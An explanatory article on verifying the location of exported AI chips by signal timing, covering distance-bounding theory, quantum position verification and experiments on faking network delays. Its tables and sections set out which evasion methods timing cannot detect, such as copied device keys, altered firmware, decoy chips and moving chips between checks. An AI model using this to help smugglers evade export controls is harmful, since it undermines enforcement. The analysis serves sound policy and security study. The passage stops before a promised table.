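# Spoofing and circumvention of chip location verification

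## How a chip proves where it is, and what an evader must break

Chip location verification is a set of methods for establishing where an AI chip is after its maker has sold it. Interest in it comes mainly from export control. The United States restricts sales of its most powerful AI chips, chiefly Nvidia's, to China, Russia and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the arm of the US Commerce Department that enforces those restrictions, wants to know whether chips sold elsewhere have stayed there. Spoofing here means making a chip in a forbidden country appear to be in a permitted one. Circumvention is any way of keeping such a chip running or unnoticed despite the check, including spoofing.

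### Why the check comes after the sale

An export licence specifies where a chip may go, but BIS has few ways to track it afterwards. Nvidia sells some chips directly to their users. Others pass through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, then distributors, then a diffuse network of small resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they know the reseller means to divert them. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald describes the usual smuggling route, in which a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears.

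Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips with the combined computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 data-centre chips were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000 H100-equivalents, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation, reported in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China, some through Southeast Asian ports and others through purchases by universities.

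BIS is small and inspections take a lot of labour, but its more basic difficulty is knowing where to send inspectors. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that once chips are overseas, BIS has no idea which of them deserve a closer look. Knowing only which country a chip is in would help, because it would separate the chips that are very likely compliant from those worth investigating. This is why a method with an error of several hundred kilometres is a serious candidate for verifying location.

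### From registration to verdict

The leading proposal uses timing. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply from a chip proves that the chip is near. The scheme's main source is *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls their analysis the most detailed on the subject. With small variations, the check runs as follows.

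1. Before the sale, the manufacturer stores in each chip a device key, a secret number unique to that chip. Someone, perhaps the manufacturer and perhaps BIS, enters the chip in a registry together with its owner and the place where it should run.
2. Once the chip is at work in a data centre, a landmark (a server at a known place) sends it a challenge, which is a fresh random number, and notes the time.
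3. The chip signs the challenge with its device key and sends it back. Because the number is new each time, nobody can record an old answer and play it again. The reply can also carry an attestation, a signed statement by which the chip proves its identity and the state of its firmware, the low-level software built into it.
4. The landmark notes when the signed reply arrives. The time between sending and receiving is the round-trip time.
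5. The landmark converts the round-trip time into a delay bound, the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
6. The verifier, meaning the party that decides whether the chip is where it should be, compares that distance with a map. If no forbidden territory lies within the bound, the chip passes. If some does, the chip may still be innocent, but it has not proved so, and the verifier can ask questions, send an inspector or, on a chip built with a remote lock, restrict its use.

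Much of the hardware already exists. The H100 contains a protected area that could hold the key and do the signing, and by 2025 developers had demonstrated the method on H100s, using rented Google cloud servers as landmarks, according to Transformer.

The conversion in the fifth step is one line of arithmetic:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling out and back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. That is 200 km per millisecond, so every millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 km to the bound.

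*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses the same formula and stresses that its evidence is one-sided. Whoever controls the machine can delay a reply to seem farther away, but cannot make it arrive sooner than the signal could travel. A short time is therefore strong evidence that the machine is near. A long time shows very little, even if nobody has tampered with the reply, because internet traffic takes detours, queues and changes networks. IAPS gives an average of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, and 349 between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. If a chip has to prove it is close, an evader gains nothing by slowing its replies and must instead make it appear to reply quickly.

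### A landmark in Osaka

IAPS illustrates the method with a Japanese company that buys a controlled chip. The nearest landmark is in Osaka. In the first case, the company installs the chip in Tokyo, as it promised. In the second, it resells the chip to a restricted Chinese company, which installs it in Shanghai.

| True place of the chip | One-way time | Round-trip time | Bound at fibre speed | Bound at light speed in a vacuum |
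|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 4.665 ms | 9.33 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | 24.24 ms | 48.48 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km |

At fibre speed, the Tokyo chip passes because China lies outside a 933 km radius around Osaka. Part of North Korea lies inside it, but IAPS discounts this, arguing that a machine there could hardly reach Osaka in under five milliseconds. That argument rests on a judgement about North Korea's internet connections, not on the speed of light. The Shanghai chip fails because its circle, with a radius of 4,848 km, covers most of China, and the verifier cannot rule China out.

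IAPS gives both times as one-way and multiplies them by the full signal speed, which agrees with the formula above once the times are doubled. If they were instead round-trip times, which the common ping tool reports, the bounds would halve to about 466 km and 2,424 km, and both verdicts would stay the same.

In the example, Tokyo is only about 400 km from Osaka, and light in a straight fibre would make the round trip in 4 milliseconds. Detours and switching account for the rest of the 9.33 milliseconds. Real networks vary, so a verifier that sets its limit too tight will produce false rejections, failing chips that are in permitted places. A looser limit creates slack, the gap between the slowest reply the verifier accepts and the fastest honest one, and an attacker can use it to hide extra distance. If the Osaka landmark accepted any reply within 15 milliseconds, the bound would be 1,500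 km, and Shanghai, a little under 1,400 km away, would fall inside it. A smuggler there would still need a nearly straight cable, more than three times as fast as the public route in the table. With such a cable, the verifier would pass a chip in a forbidden place, which is called a false acceptance.

The choice of signal speed involves the same trade-off. Radio and laser links through air or space run at close to the full speed of light, so a cautious verifier would use 300 km per millisecond, which no attacker can beat. At that speed, the honest chip in Tokyo gets a bound of 1,400 km, which reaches the Chinese coast, so it fails. IAPS tried the stricter speed on real network timings and expected such false rejections quite often, perhaps in more than half of cases. A nearer landmark, in this case one in Tokyo, would help. IAPS proposes a few landmarks for each continent far from restricted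 countries and roughly one per major city in East Asia and other border regions. It estimated that these several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million in total over several years.

### Why not GPS or an IP address

Satellite positioning is far more precise, to within a few metres in good conditions. But a GPS receiver calculates its own position from the signals it receives, and the verifier has to trust the result. Civilian GPS signals are not encrypted. *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* (2025) explains that a transmitter can make a receiver lock on to false signals by sending them in the right format and at higher power. IAPS cites one demonstration that cost about $200, and another in which University of Texas researchers steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments registering anything wrong. Satellite signals also often fail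 to penetrate data centre walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes.

An IP address, the number used to route internet traffic to a machine, is even weaker evidence of location. It shows where traffic joins the public network, and anyone can move that point by renting a virtual private network or a server abroad. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) lists relays, proxies and private networks as ways to control where IP-based methods place a machine, and includes plain ping timing among the methods they defeat.

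The Osaka scheme avoids the problem in that last item by requiring a signature. Any machine can answer an ordinary ping, so a proxy (equipment in a permitted country that stands between the landmark and the hidden chip) can reply immediately and produce the expected round-trip time. A proxy without the device key cannot sign the challenge, so it has to relay the challenge and the reply unchanged between the landmark and the distant chip, which lengthens the round-trip time.

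### What a pass takes for granted

A delay bound applies only to whatever device signed the reply. To conclude that a particular chip is in a permitted country, the verifier must rely on six further assumptions, and an evader can succeed if any one of them is false.

| A pass assumes that | The attack on it |
|---|---|
| the device key is only in that chip | extracting or stealing the key, so that a proxy can sign |
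| the firmware is honest | running altered or outdated firmware |
| the landmark is honest | taking over, coercing or imitating a landmark |
| the clock is right | falsifying the recorded times, or stalling the chip's own clock |
| the chip answers often enough | moving it after a pass, or keeping it offline |
| the registry entry belongs to that chip | swapping chips, or answering with a decoy |

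The speed-of-light limit does not protect against most of these. If a proxy in Osaka holds a copy of the key, its replies are quick and correctly signed, and the distance bound is correct for the proxy rather than the chip. For this case, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* proposes also tying the reply to the chip through a fingerprint of its tiny internal delays, which differ from chip to chip. A proxy chip would not reproduce the pattern on record. The method suits rented chips whose customers have no access to the manufacturer's own attestation, but its guarantees are weaker than those of a well-protected key.

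How much an evader gains from breaking a key depends on how many chips the attack works on. Some attacks take days of work on each chip, while a class break, once developed, works on every chip of a model with little extra work. Firmware is a natural place to look for a class break, because all chips of a model run the same code. A manufacturer can fix a flaw with an update, but only if owners can't reinstall the flawed version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judged that the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware was probably not secure enough.

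In *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen recommend that an independent operator certified by BIS run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip maker running them would be policing its own customers. The paper also recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner. Without such a body, the sixth assumption becomes less reliable with each resale.

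If the landmark does all the timing, as in the steps above, the chip needs no accurate clock of its own unless it must lock itself after going too long without passing a check. The longest a chip may go without proving its location is called the check-in interval, and between check-ins the chip could be anywhere. A chip that has not yet started work does not answer at all. Avellar and Grunewald therefore warn that timing reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, and Transformer reports that investigators have found that most smuggling occurs in transit.

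### Three tiers of attacker

How much any of these gaps matters depends on the attacker. IAPS sorts attackers into three tiers, borrowed from a 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security. Minimally adversarial attackers, such as an American technology company, spend little and are very averse to being caught. Covertly adversarial attackers, such as international shell companies and firms with suspicious ties to a hostile government, will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. Openly adversarial attackers, such as a state and its intelligence services, spend very heavily and do not mind being discovered. According to IAPS, basic security is enough against the first tier, the second requires exceptionally secure hardware or software, and the third requires provable security.

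IAPS expects even an imperfect timing check to deter attackers in the minimal tier and probably those in the covert tier, since a covert attacker must keep its false locations plausible all the time. The expectation about the covert tier is open to doubt, because the tiers combine budget with fear of being caught, and the two need not go together. The usual smuggling route depends on shell companies that plan to vanish within months. Such a company has the modest budget of the covert tier, but it has little to fear from discovery, which puts it closer to the open tier.

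### What is in use now

The nearest thing to a working system is Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia software announced in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. On 30 November 2026, in a release headed *NVIDIA Announces Expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance Programs*, Nvidia said it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to use the software. According to the release, customers can use a secure tool to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia will also continue to check customers' sites in person after shipment.

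TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reports that the software had been largely optional until then. The change came eleven days after new Commerce Department rules took effect. Those rules require a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre, wherever it is, that supplies large amounts of computing to companies in countries barred from buying the chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes a method that combines server data with communication delays, similar to the Osaka check. How well the software would resist a hostile customer is uncertain, because customers deploy it on machines they control. The requirement as announced applies to cloud providers, while the routes that C4ADS mapped include universities and transshipment.

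The Chip Security Act would require exporters to secure advanced chips with some means of detecting diversion. The bill passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026 and was still being negotiated in mid-November as part of the annual defence bill, with a final text due in December, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The Chip Security Act would accept several mechanisms, including timing checks and on-site audits. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the tracking mandates untested and potentially infeasible. Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could of course implement the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia has not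 confirmed this.

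## What the theory of delay bounds rules out

The timing check on AI chips is based on distance bounding, which the cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum published in 1993. In their example, a computer controlling a door needs to confirm that the person responding to it is a few metres away and is not relaying answers from someone elsewhere. Cryptographers have attacked and repaired such protocols ever since, and most of what they learned applies to chips.

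### The original protocol and its frauds

Cremers, Rasmussen and colleagues describe the Brands and Chaum protocol in *Distance Hijacking Attacks on Distance Bounding Protocols*. To verify a chip's location, a landmark would do the timing and the chip would be the prover, the device that must show its distance. The chip first picks a string of random bits and sends the landmark a commitment, which fixes the string without revealing it. The landmark then sends its own random bits one at a time. The chip compares each with the next bit of its string and immediately returns a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match. Afterwards, the chip reveals the string and signs a record of the whole exchange.

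The chip cannot answer early, because each answer depends on a bit it has not yet received. Comparing two bits takes almost no time, so nearly all of the measured delay is the signal's travel time. The scheme for AI chips is cruder, since the chip signs one large challenge and the landmark times the whole exchange, including the signing.

Cryptographers sort the attacks by who takes part. In distance fraud, a dishonest prover far away acts alone, typically by replying before the challenge arrives. A smuggler would have to alter a chip in Shanghai so that it answers too soon. A fresh random challenge stops this, because the chip would have to guess a long random number to reply early. An ordinary ping is weaker because, as Roeschlin, Markakis and colleagues point out in *Incentivizing Geographic Diversity for Decentralized Systems*, nothing ties the reply cryptographically to the request,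 so the responder can send it prematurely.

In a relay attack, or mafia fraud by its older name, an attacker passes messages between an honest prover and the verifier. This is the closest match to ordinary smuggling, because the hidden chip works as its maker intended while its owner controls the cables and has a proxy near the landmark.

In terrorist fraud, a distant prover cooperates with an accomplice who is close to the verifier. Bussard and Bagga (2004) note in *Distance-Bounding Proof of Knowledge Protocols to Avoid Terrorist Fraud Attacks* that Brands and Chaum left this problem open, and they propose an extension to prevent it. In Brands and Chaum's original protocol, the prover can give its random bits to the accomplice beforehand, let the accomplice handle the rapid exchange, and sign the record itself afterwards, so it never has to share its key.

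The usual remedy is to design the protocol so that a prover can help an accomplice only by revealing its key. Cremers and colleagues explain that this assumes the prover is unwilling to do so, perhaps because the accomplice could later impersonate it. The assumption fails for smuggled chips. A smuggler would willingly give a chip's key to his own proxy, and is prevented only because the manufacturer built the chip to keep the key from its owner. As long as the chip keeps its key secret, the smuggler cannot give the proxy anything useful in advance of a timed signature, because every reply is a signature on a number that nobody knew before.

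Cremers and colleagues added a fourth attack, distance hijacking, in which a dishonest prover exploits an honest one nearby. The honest prover completes the rapid exchange, and the dishonest one then blocks its final signature and substitutes its own. For example, an honest chip in Osaka could complete the rapid exchange and a hidden chip in Shanghai could sign the record, a step that is not timed. The verifier would then assign the Osaka chip's distance to the Shanghai chip. Every protocol they examined that followed the Brands and Chaum pattern was vulnerable, but the repairs they propose need no extra messages or cryptographic operations.

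Timing the signature prevents this attack because the Shanghai chip's signature would arrive too late, which is an argument for the cruder scheme. Signing takes time, so a designer might want to move it out of the timed part to get tighter bounds. That would make the hijacking attack possible again unless the designer also adopted the repairs.

A similar gap can exist inside a single server. Most AI chips cannot run the checking protocol, so an ordinary processor in the same machine runs it for them. IAPS specifies that this processor should only relay messages the AI chip has signed, and must not be able to copy the chip's credentials or use them remotely. If the processor could answer the timed challenges itself, the delay bound would apply only to the processor, and the AI chip could be in another country.

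### Why a proxy needs the key

As long as the hidden chip's key stays secret, a proxy can only relay the challenge and the signed reply. The round-trip time then obeys

round-trip time ≥ 2 × (landmark to proxy + proxy to chip) ÷ signal speed

The distance from landmark to proxy plus the distance from proxy to chip can never be less than the straight-line distance from landmark to chip. If the landmark is in Osaka, the proxy in Tokyo and the chip in Shanghai, the signal travels about 400 km to the proxy and about 1,750 km on to the chip, then returns the same way. Over straight fibre, the round trip takes about 21.5 milliseconds, compared with 14 milliseconds over a direct cable between Osaka and Shanghai. A proxy on the direct route would add no distance.

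The proxy can carry the traffic on a private line that avoids the detours and queues of the public internet. The reply may then arrive sooner than it would from Shanghai over the public internet, but never sooner than a signal could cover the distance.

Using a genuine chip as the proxy does not help either. A second chip in Tokyo can sign quickly, but it signs with its own key. The verifier looks up that key in the registry and learns that the Tokyo chip is in range, but it still has no response from the hidden chip. The trick works only if the registry lists the wrong key for the hidden chip, or if the owner had the Tokyo chip registered in its place. Timing rules cannot correct either of these record-keeping failures.

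### Why a copied key defeats every limit

Tightening the limit does not stop a proxy that holds a copy of the hidden chip's key, because the smuggler can place the proxy in the same building as the landmark. More generally, Cremers and colleagues state that a verifier cannot tell a prover from anyone else who knows its long-term key. Their formal definition counts a distance bound as correct if either the prover or its identifying key lies within it, so the bound the landmark gets by measuring the proxy is correct under that definition.

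*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying each chip solely by a hardware fingerprint, so that there is no key for an attacker to extract. A program makes the parts of a chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed forms the fingerprint. The landmark sends a fresh random number that changes the conditions of the race, so an old fingerprint is useless. In tests on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, one run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time.

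Each run, however, takes about 2.9 seconds, all of it inside the timed reply, so the verifier must subtract the expected running time to see how long the signal travelled. If running times varied by 1%, the uncertainty would be 29 milliseconds, or 2,900 km of fibre. Tee and Happel warn that an attacker could hide extra distance in that variation, or gain time by optimising the program or running the chip faster than its rated speed. The method would therefore protect against copied keys but would give much weaker evidence about distance, at least until someone produces a far quicker fingerprint.

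Signing with a key raises the same problem on a smaller scale. A verifier that counts signing time as travel time stays safe, but it overestimates the distance to every honest chip. If it subtracts a standard allowance for signing, an attacker who signs faster than expected can appear closer by 100 km for each millisecond saved if the link is ordinary fibre, or by 150 km if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum.

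### 13.3 milliseconds or 20

If the nearest forbidden territory is 2,000 km from a landmark, a signal must cover 4,000 km to get there and back. That takes 13.3 milliseconds at the speed of light in a vacuum and 20 milliseconds in ordinary glass fibre. A verifier could set its time limit at either figure.

| Limit | Reach for honest chips on straight fibre | Reach at typical internet speed | Farthest a chip could hide behind a light-speed link |
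|---|---|---|---|
| 13.3 ms (vacuum) | 1,333 km | about 890 km | 2,000 km |
| 20 ms (fibre) | 2,000 km | about 1,330 km | 3,000 km |

These distances ignore signing and switching time. The internet column assumes that internet traffic has an effective speed of four-ninths of the speed of light in a vacuum, a rule of thumb cited in *CPV* by Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot.

A faster link cannot help a chip outside the permitted distance meet the 13.3-millisecond limit, but a chip that really is 1,500 km from the landmark, as claimed, also fails, even over a perfectly straight fibre cable. At typical internet speeds, correctly located chips start to fail at around 890 km.

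The 20-millisecond limit lets more honest chips pass, but it also leaves 6.7 milliseconds of slack for an attacker with a faster medium. Microwave links send signals through the air, and hollow-core fibre guides light through a hollow channel instead of solid glass. *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices* (Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes both as carrying signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum. It also notes that buried cables rarely follow a straight line, which reduces hollow-core fibre's advantage. A smuggler 2,000 km away would have to fit every detour, the signing, and any switching between radio and fibre into those 6.7 milliseconds. IAPS thinks the switching alone might make the attack infeasible, and suggests calculating the limit from the vacuum speed of light if the threat becomes serious.

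Dark fibre, meaning unused strands in existing cables that a customer can lease, is much easier to obtain. IAPS estimates that it costs very roughly $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, so a 2,000 km line would cost between about $120,000 and $1.9 million a month. But the signal still travels through glass, so a reply from 2,000 km away takes at least 20 milliseconds. Dark fibre becomes useful when a verifier allows more time for replies than the distance requires, perhaps to avoid failing compliant chips on poor connections. How much extra time a verifier must allow on real networks has to be measured.

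A nearer landmark makes either limit easier for an honest chip to meet. *geoAR* (2026), a draft location-claim format from the IETF, which develops internet standards, mentions an extreme case in which a machine is less than one nanosecond of fibre (about 20 cm) from another whose location is known.

### Why "exactly here" is harder than "not farther than"

Tampering can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel, so every honest measurement gives a true upper limit on the chip's distance from a landmark. Each limit defines a circle around its landmark, and a chip whose key is secret must be where all the circles overlap. Delaying the replies enlarges the circles, but the chip's true position stays inside them.

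A verifier can be fooled if it treats the measured time as an estimate of the actual distance. According to Roeschlin and colleagues, a lone machine can then pretend to be somewhere else if and only if it is at least as close as the false position to every landmark that measures it. They measure closeness in network delay, but straight-line distances illustrate the idea. Seoul is about 870 km from Shanghai and 1,160 km from Tokyo. If the only landmark were in Seoul, a chip in Shanghai could wait 2.9 milliseconds before replying and look just like one in Tokyo. A second landmark in Osaka would expose it, because Shanghai is much farther from Osaka than Tokyo is, and the chip would have to speed up its reply.

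A verifier that used only upper limits would not have been fooled. A circle of 1,160 km around Seoul includes Shanghai, so a chip with those timings could not have passed the check from Seoul, even if it really was in Tokyo. This is why it is safer to check whether the bound includes forbidden territory than whether the reply took about as long as expected. It also means that an honest chip may fail every check if there is no suitable landmark.

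Abdou and colleagues tried to come closer to confirming a device's location while still giving an attacker little to gain from adding delay. In their method, three landmarks form a triangle around the claimed position, and lines from the device to the corners make three smaller triangles. The areas of the smaller triangles add up to the area of the large one if the device is inside it, and to more if the device is outside. The method uses delays in place of lengths and accepts the claim if the areas roughly match in enough repeated measurements. Longer delays tend to make the smaller triangles too big or produce lengths that cannot form a triangle, and both count against the device.

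The method compares the device's delays with those between the landmarks without converting them into absolute distances. This makes it resistant to congestion that slows all the connections equally, but the proof no longer depends on the speed of light. A device outside the triangle with unusually fast private lines would produce smaller areas than it should, which would help it pass. For export control, a simple upper limit on the device's distance from a nearby landmark is cruder but safer.

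### When several provers work together

In *Position Based Cryptography* (2009), Chandran, Goyal and colleagues proved that adding more landmarks cannot establish a device's exact position if location is the only thing distinguishing an honest device from its imitators. Their proof gives an explicit attack that works against any classical protocol, meaning any that does not use quantum effects.

Suppose several landmarks surround P, the place where the attackers want to appear to be. The attackers choose a sphere centered on P that has every landmark outside it. They put a device at each point where a straight line from a landmark to P crosses the sphere. Let *a* be the time a signal takes to travel from the sphere to P.

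1. A landmark's message reaches the device on its line *a* earlier than it would have reached P.
2. That device shares the message with all the others, with small delays chosen so that every device, including itself, has it exactly 2*a* after the interception. This is always possible because no two points on the sphere are more than 2*a* apart.
3. Every device now has the message *a* later than an honest device at P would have had it. Each one performs the honest device's calculation and is therefore running *a* late.
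4. Each device sends the answer to the landmark on its own line. It is closer to that landmark than P is, by exactly *a*, so the answer arrives on time.

No landmark can detect a difference, however many there are. More computing power for the verifier does not help, and neither does stronger encryption.

The result need not apply to chips, because the calculation in step 3 lets the attackers imitate the honest device only if they know everything it knows. Chandran and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier could avoid the problem by first giving every prover unclonable, tamper-proof hardware that contains a secret. They set this option aside to study location as the sole credential, but chip verification relies on such hardware. The theorem therefore applies to chips with secret keys only once a smuggler has copies of a key, and then no arrangement of landmarks can restore the proof. The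 smuggler needs only one copy nearby if there is a single landmark, but several copies and precise coordination if there are many.

Chandran and colleagues also found a way to prove location without a secret, provided that attackers can store only a limited amount of data. In the simplest version, one landmark broadcasts an enormous random string and another sends a short key, timed so that the two meet at P. A device at P uses the key to pick out the right part of the string as it arrives. Attackers elsewhere receive the string before they know which part matters, and cannot store it all. Brody, Dziembowski and colleagues note in *Position-Based Cryptography and Multiparty Communication Complexity* that the security proof needs further restrictions on the attackers besides limited memory. The protocol also assumes that messages travel in straight lines at the speed of light, which does not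 describe a data centre's internet connection well.

### What quantum methods add

*Position-Based Quantum Cryptography*, by Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues, showed that attackers can defeat any quantum protocol for verifying location if they share enough entanglement. Entanglement is a quantum link between particles that makes their measurement results correlate more strongly than any advance plan could. Researchers had hoped quantum protocols would be secure because the attack on classical ones depends on copying the landmarks' messages, and nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. Since that result, they have concentrated on designing protocols that take an impractically large amount of entanglement to defeat.

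Kavuri and colleagues ran what they describe as the first complete demonstration, in a building of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Two verifier stations stood 195 metres apart with a prover station between them. One verifier produced pairs of entangled photons, kept one of each pair and sent the other to the prover. Both verifiers then sent the prover a random bit, and the two bits together determined which of two measurements the prover made. The prover returned the result to both verifiers, who checked the timing and tested whether the results showed correlations that only entanglement can produce.

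The equipment made about 250,000 such trials per second, and one complete check took two or four minutes, depending on which attackers it had to exclude. The honest prover passed 224 of 232 checks of the basic version and 102 of 103 of the stronger one. Under the protocol's assumptions, attackers outside the target region would have at most a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of passing. The region's volume was 4.53 times smaller than the smallest that a classical protocol with the same delays could have secured.

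The assumptions are demanding. The verifiers' stations must be physically secure and have trustworthy conventional computers and clocks, although the quantum equipment need not be trusted. The basic version assumes that attackers share no entanglement before each trial, and the stronger version allows them, on average, only about 1/250 of what the experiment's source was designed to produce. Two attackers who shared two pairs of particles, each as entangled as a pair from the source, could have broken the version that Kavuri and colleagues ran. The team proved that longer challenges would make such an attack harder, but its experiment used single bits.

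The protocol is also a poor fit for AI chips. The prover needed a superconducting photon detector and fast, direct cables, and Kavuri and colleagues expect longer distances to require line-of-sight laser or radio links. More fundamentally, a pass proves only that someone operated a quantum device inside the target region, not that an AI chip is there. A smuggler could run an honest quantum station in Malaysia and keep the chips in China. The verifier would still need to link each chip to the station, which would again require device keys or inspections.

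### Which attacks timing can stop

All of these bounds assume that an honest landmark measures the delay. If the chip measures it instead, perhaps to decide whether to lock itself, its owner can surround it with false servers. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus says that a private data centre could imitate Google's servers well enough to convince a chip that it was 5 milliseconds from one. He proposes authenticating the connection so that the chip can recognise a false server.

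The table below covers attacks on a scheme in which the landmark times a signed reply, except for the rows on later signing and imitated landmarks, which apply to other designs.

| Attack | Effect of timing | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Replying before the challenge arrives | Ruled out | Nobody can predict the challenge |
| Proxy without the key, over ordinary fibre | Ruled out | Holds if the limit is no looser than the fibre threshold; otherwise the slack hides some distance |
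| Genuine nearby chip answering for a hidden one | Ruled out | The nearby chip can sign only with its own key |
| Nearby chip does the timed part, hidden chip signs later | Limited | Possible only if signing falls outside the timed part and the protocol lacks the known repairs |
| Adding delay | Limited | Cannot shrink an upper bound, but can distort an estimate of exact position |
| Proxy without the key, over microwave or hollow-core fibre | Limited | No gain at the vacuum threshold; up to half as far again at the fibre threshold |
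| Signing faster than the verifier expects | Limited | Gains 100–150 km per millisecond if the verifier subtracts a standard signing time |
| Proxy with a copied key | Invisible | The proxy's reply is identical to the chip's |
| Altered firmware that leaves the key in place | Invisible | Travel time gives no evidence about the code on the chip |
| Landmark that reports false times | Invisible | The bound is only as good as the recorded times |
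| Imitated landmarks, where the chip keeps the time | Invisible | The chip needs authentication to recognise a false server |
| Swapped registry entry or decoy chip | Invisible | The distance is right, but for the wrong chip |
| Moving the chip between checks, or keeping it offline | Invisible | A bound covers only the moment of the reply |

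## Relays and false delays on measured and simulated networks

A verifier must allow more slack when honest reply times vary more, which lets a relay add more delay without being detected. Researchers have measured this variation on the internet and simulated it on mobile networks.

### Why honest replies vary

Messages spend time in queues, and every machine on the way also takes time to process and resend them, as Gill, Ganjali and colleagues explain in *Dude, where's that IP?* (2010). Detours can add thousands of kilometres. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York might pass through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, travelling 11,050 km when the straight-line distance is about 7,500 km. In regions with less developed networks, providers may send domestic traffic abroad and back.

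*Accurate Manipulation of Delay-based Internet Geolocation* (Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, 2017) cites measurements that put the one-way speed of internet traffic between two-ninths and four-ninths of the speed of light in a vacuum, or about 67 to 133 km per millisecond. At those speeds, a round trip to a chip 500 km away takes 7.5 to 15 milliseconds, compared with 5 over straight fibre.

A signed reply has to cross the server's operating system, drivers and network card before it reaches the internet, and *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) counts all three as sources of irregular delay.

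IAPS proposes that each landmark time a chip's reply about 20 times in a row and keep the fastest result. This filters out most delays from temporary queues, but it can't remove the delay from a detour that every message takes.

### How much distance slack can hide

Suppose a smuggler puts a proxy at the permitted site and connects it to the hidden chip by *d* km of fibre. The relay adds the time a signal needs to travel *d* out and *d* back. The chip still passes if

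fastest honest reply + 2*d* ÷ fibre speed ≤ slowest accepted reply

Slack is the difference between those two replies, so the greatest distance the relay can hide is

*d* = fibre speed × slack ÷ 2

Each millisecond of slack therefore allows a relay of up to 100 km. In the example of a chip 500 km away, the fastest honest reply took 7.5 milliseconds, so a verifier that accepted replies of up to 15 milliseconds would allow a relay of up to 750 km.

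The formula assumes that the proxy reaches the landmark over the same connection as an honest chip would. In the Osaka example with a 15-millisecond limit, the slack is 5.67 milliseconds, so a proxy in Tokyo on the ordinary connection could hide a chip up to 567 km away, which does not reach Shanghai. A nearly straight private line from Shanghai to Osaka would meet the limit because it would also avoid the extra delay of the public route. The formula therefore estimates what an attacker with ordinary connections can do, while the delay bound covers any attacker who uses fibre.

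### Forging a position with false delays

Most experiments on cheating delay measurements predate the interest in AI chips and concern websites and cloud customers that want to estimate where a computer is. A common method, constraint-based geolocation, draws a circle around each landmark based on the measured delay and reports the centre of the area where the circles overlap. It sizes the circles using earlier measurements of the delays between landmarks, which show how delay relates to distance on the landmarks' own connections.

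Gill and colleagues tested an attacker who could only add delay. They used measured delays between 50 computers on PlanetLab, a research network. Each computer took a turn as the target while the other 49 served as landmarks. The attacker knew where the landmarks were and delayed each reply to make the target seem farther away.

This worked poorly over long distances, because the attacker could not speed up replies to landmarks that were closer to the false position than to the true one. The circles and their area of overlap grew, which a verifier could treat as a warning sign, so larger shifts were harder to hide. According to IAPS's summary of the results, an attacker could shift its apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Methods that also consider the route a message takes did worse, because an attacker who controls a network can make up parts of the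 route.

Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, in *On the Evasion of Delay-Based IP Geolocation* (2014), showed that an attacker could also make replies seem faster than they were, either by answering an ordinary ping early or by altering the time stamp that some ping programs rely on the target to send back.

To see how much this helped, the three researchers modelled 51 attackers, each trying to appear in 50 other places, against 122 landmarks. They altered recorded delays instead of attacking a live service. Half of the 2,550 attempts aimed to move the apparent position by at least 7,600 km. For moves of 5,000 to 11,000 km, about three-quarters of attempts came within 2,000 km of the intended place. In Gill and colleagues' experiments, about three-quarters of attempts over similar distances missed by more than 6,120 km.

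The 2017 paper separated the effect of removing delay from the effect of accurately guessing internet speeds. The table gives the median distance between where an attacker wanted to appear and where constraint-based geolocation placed the attacker.

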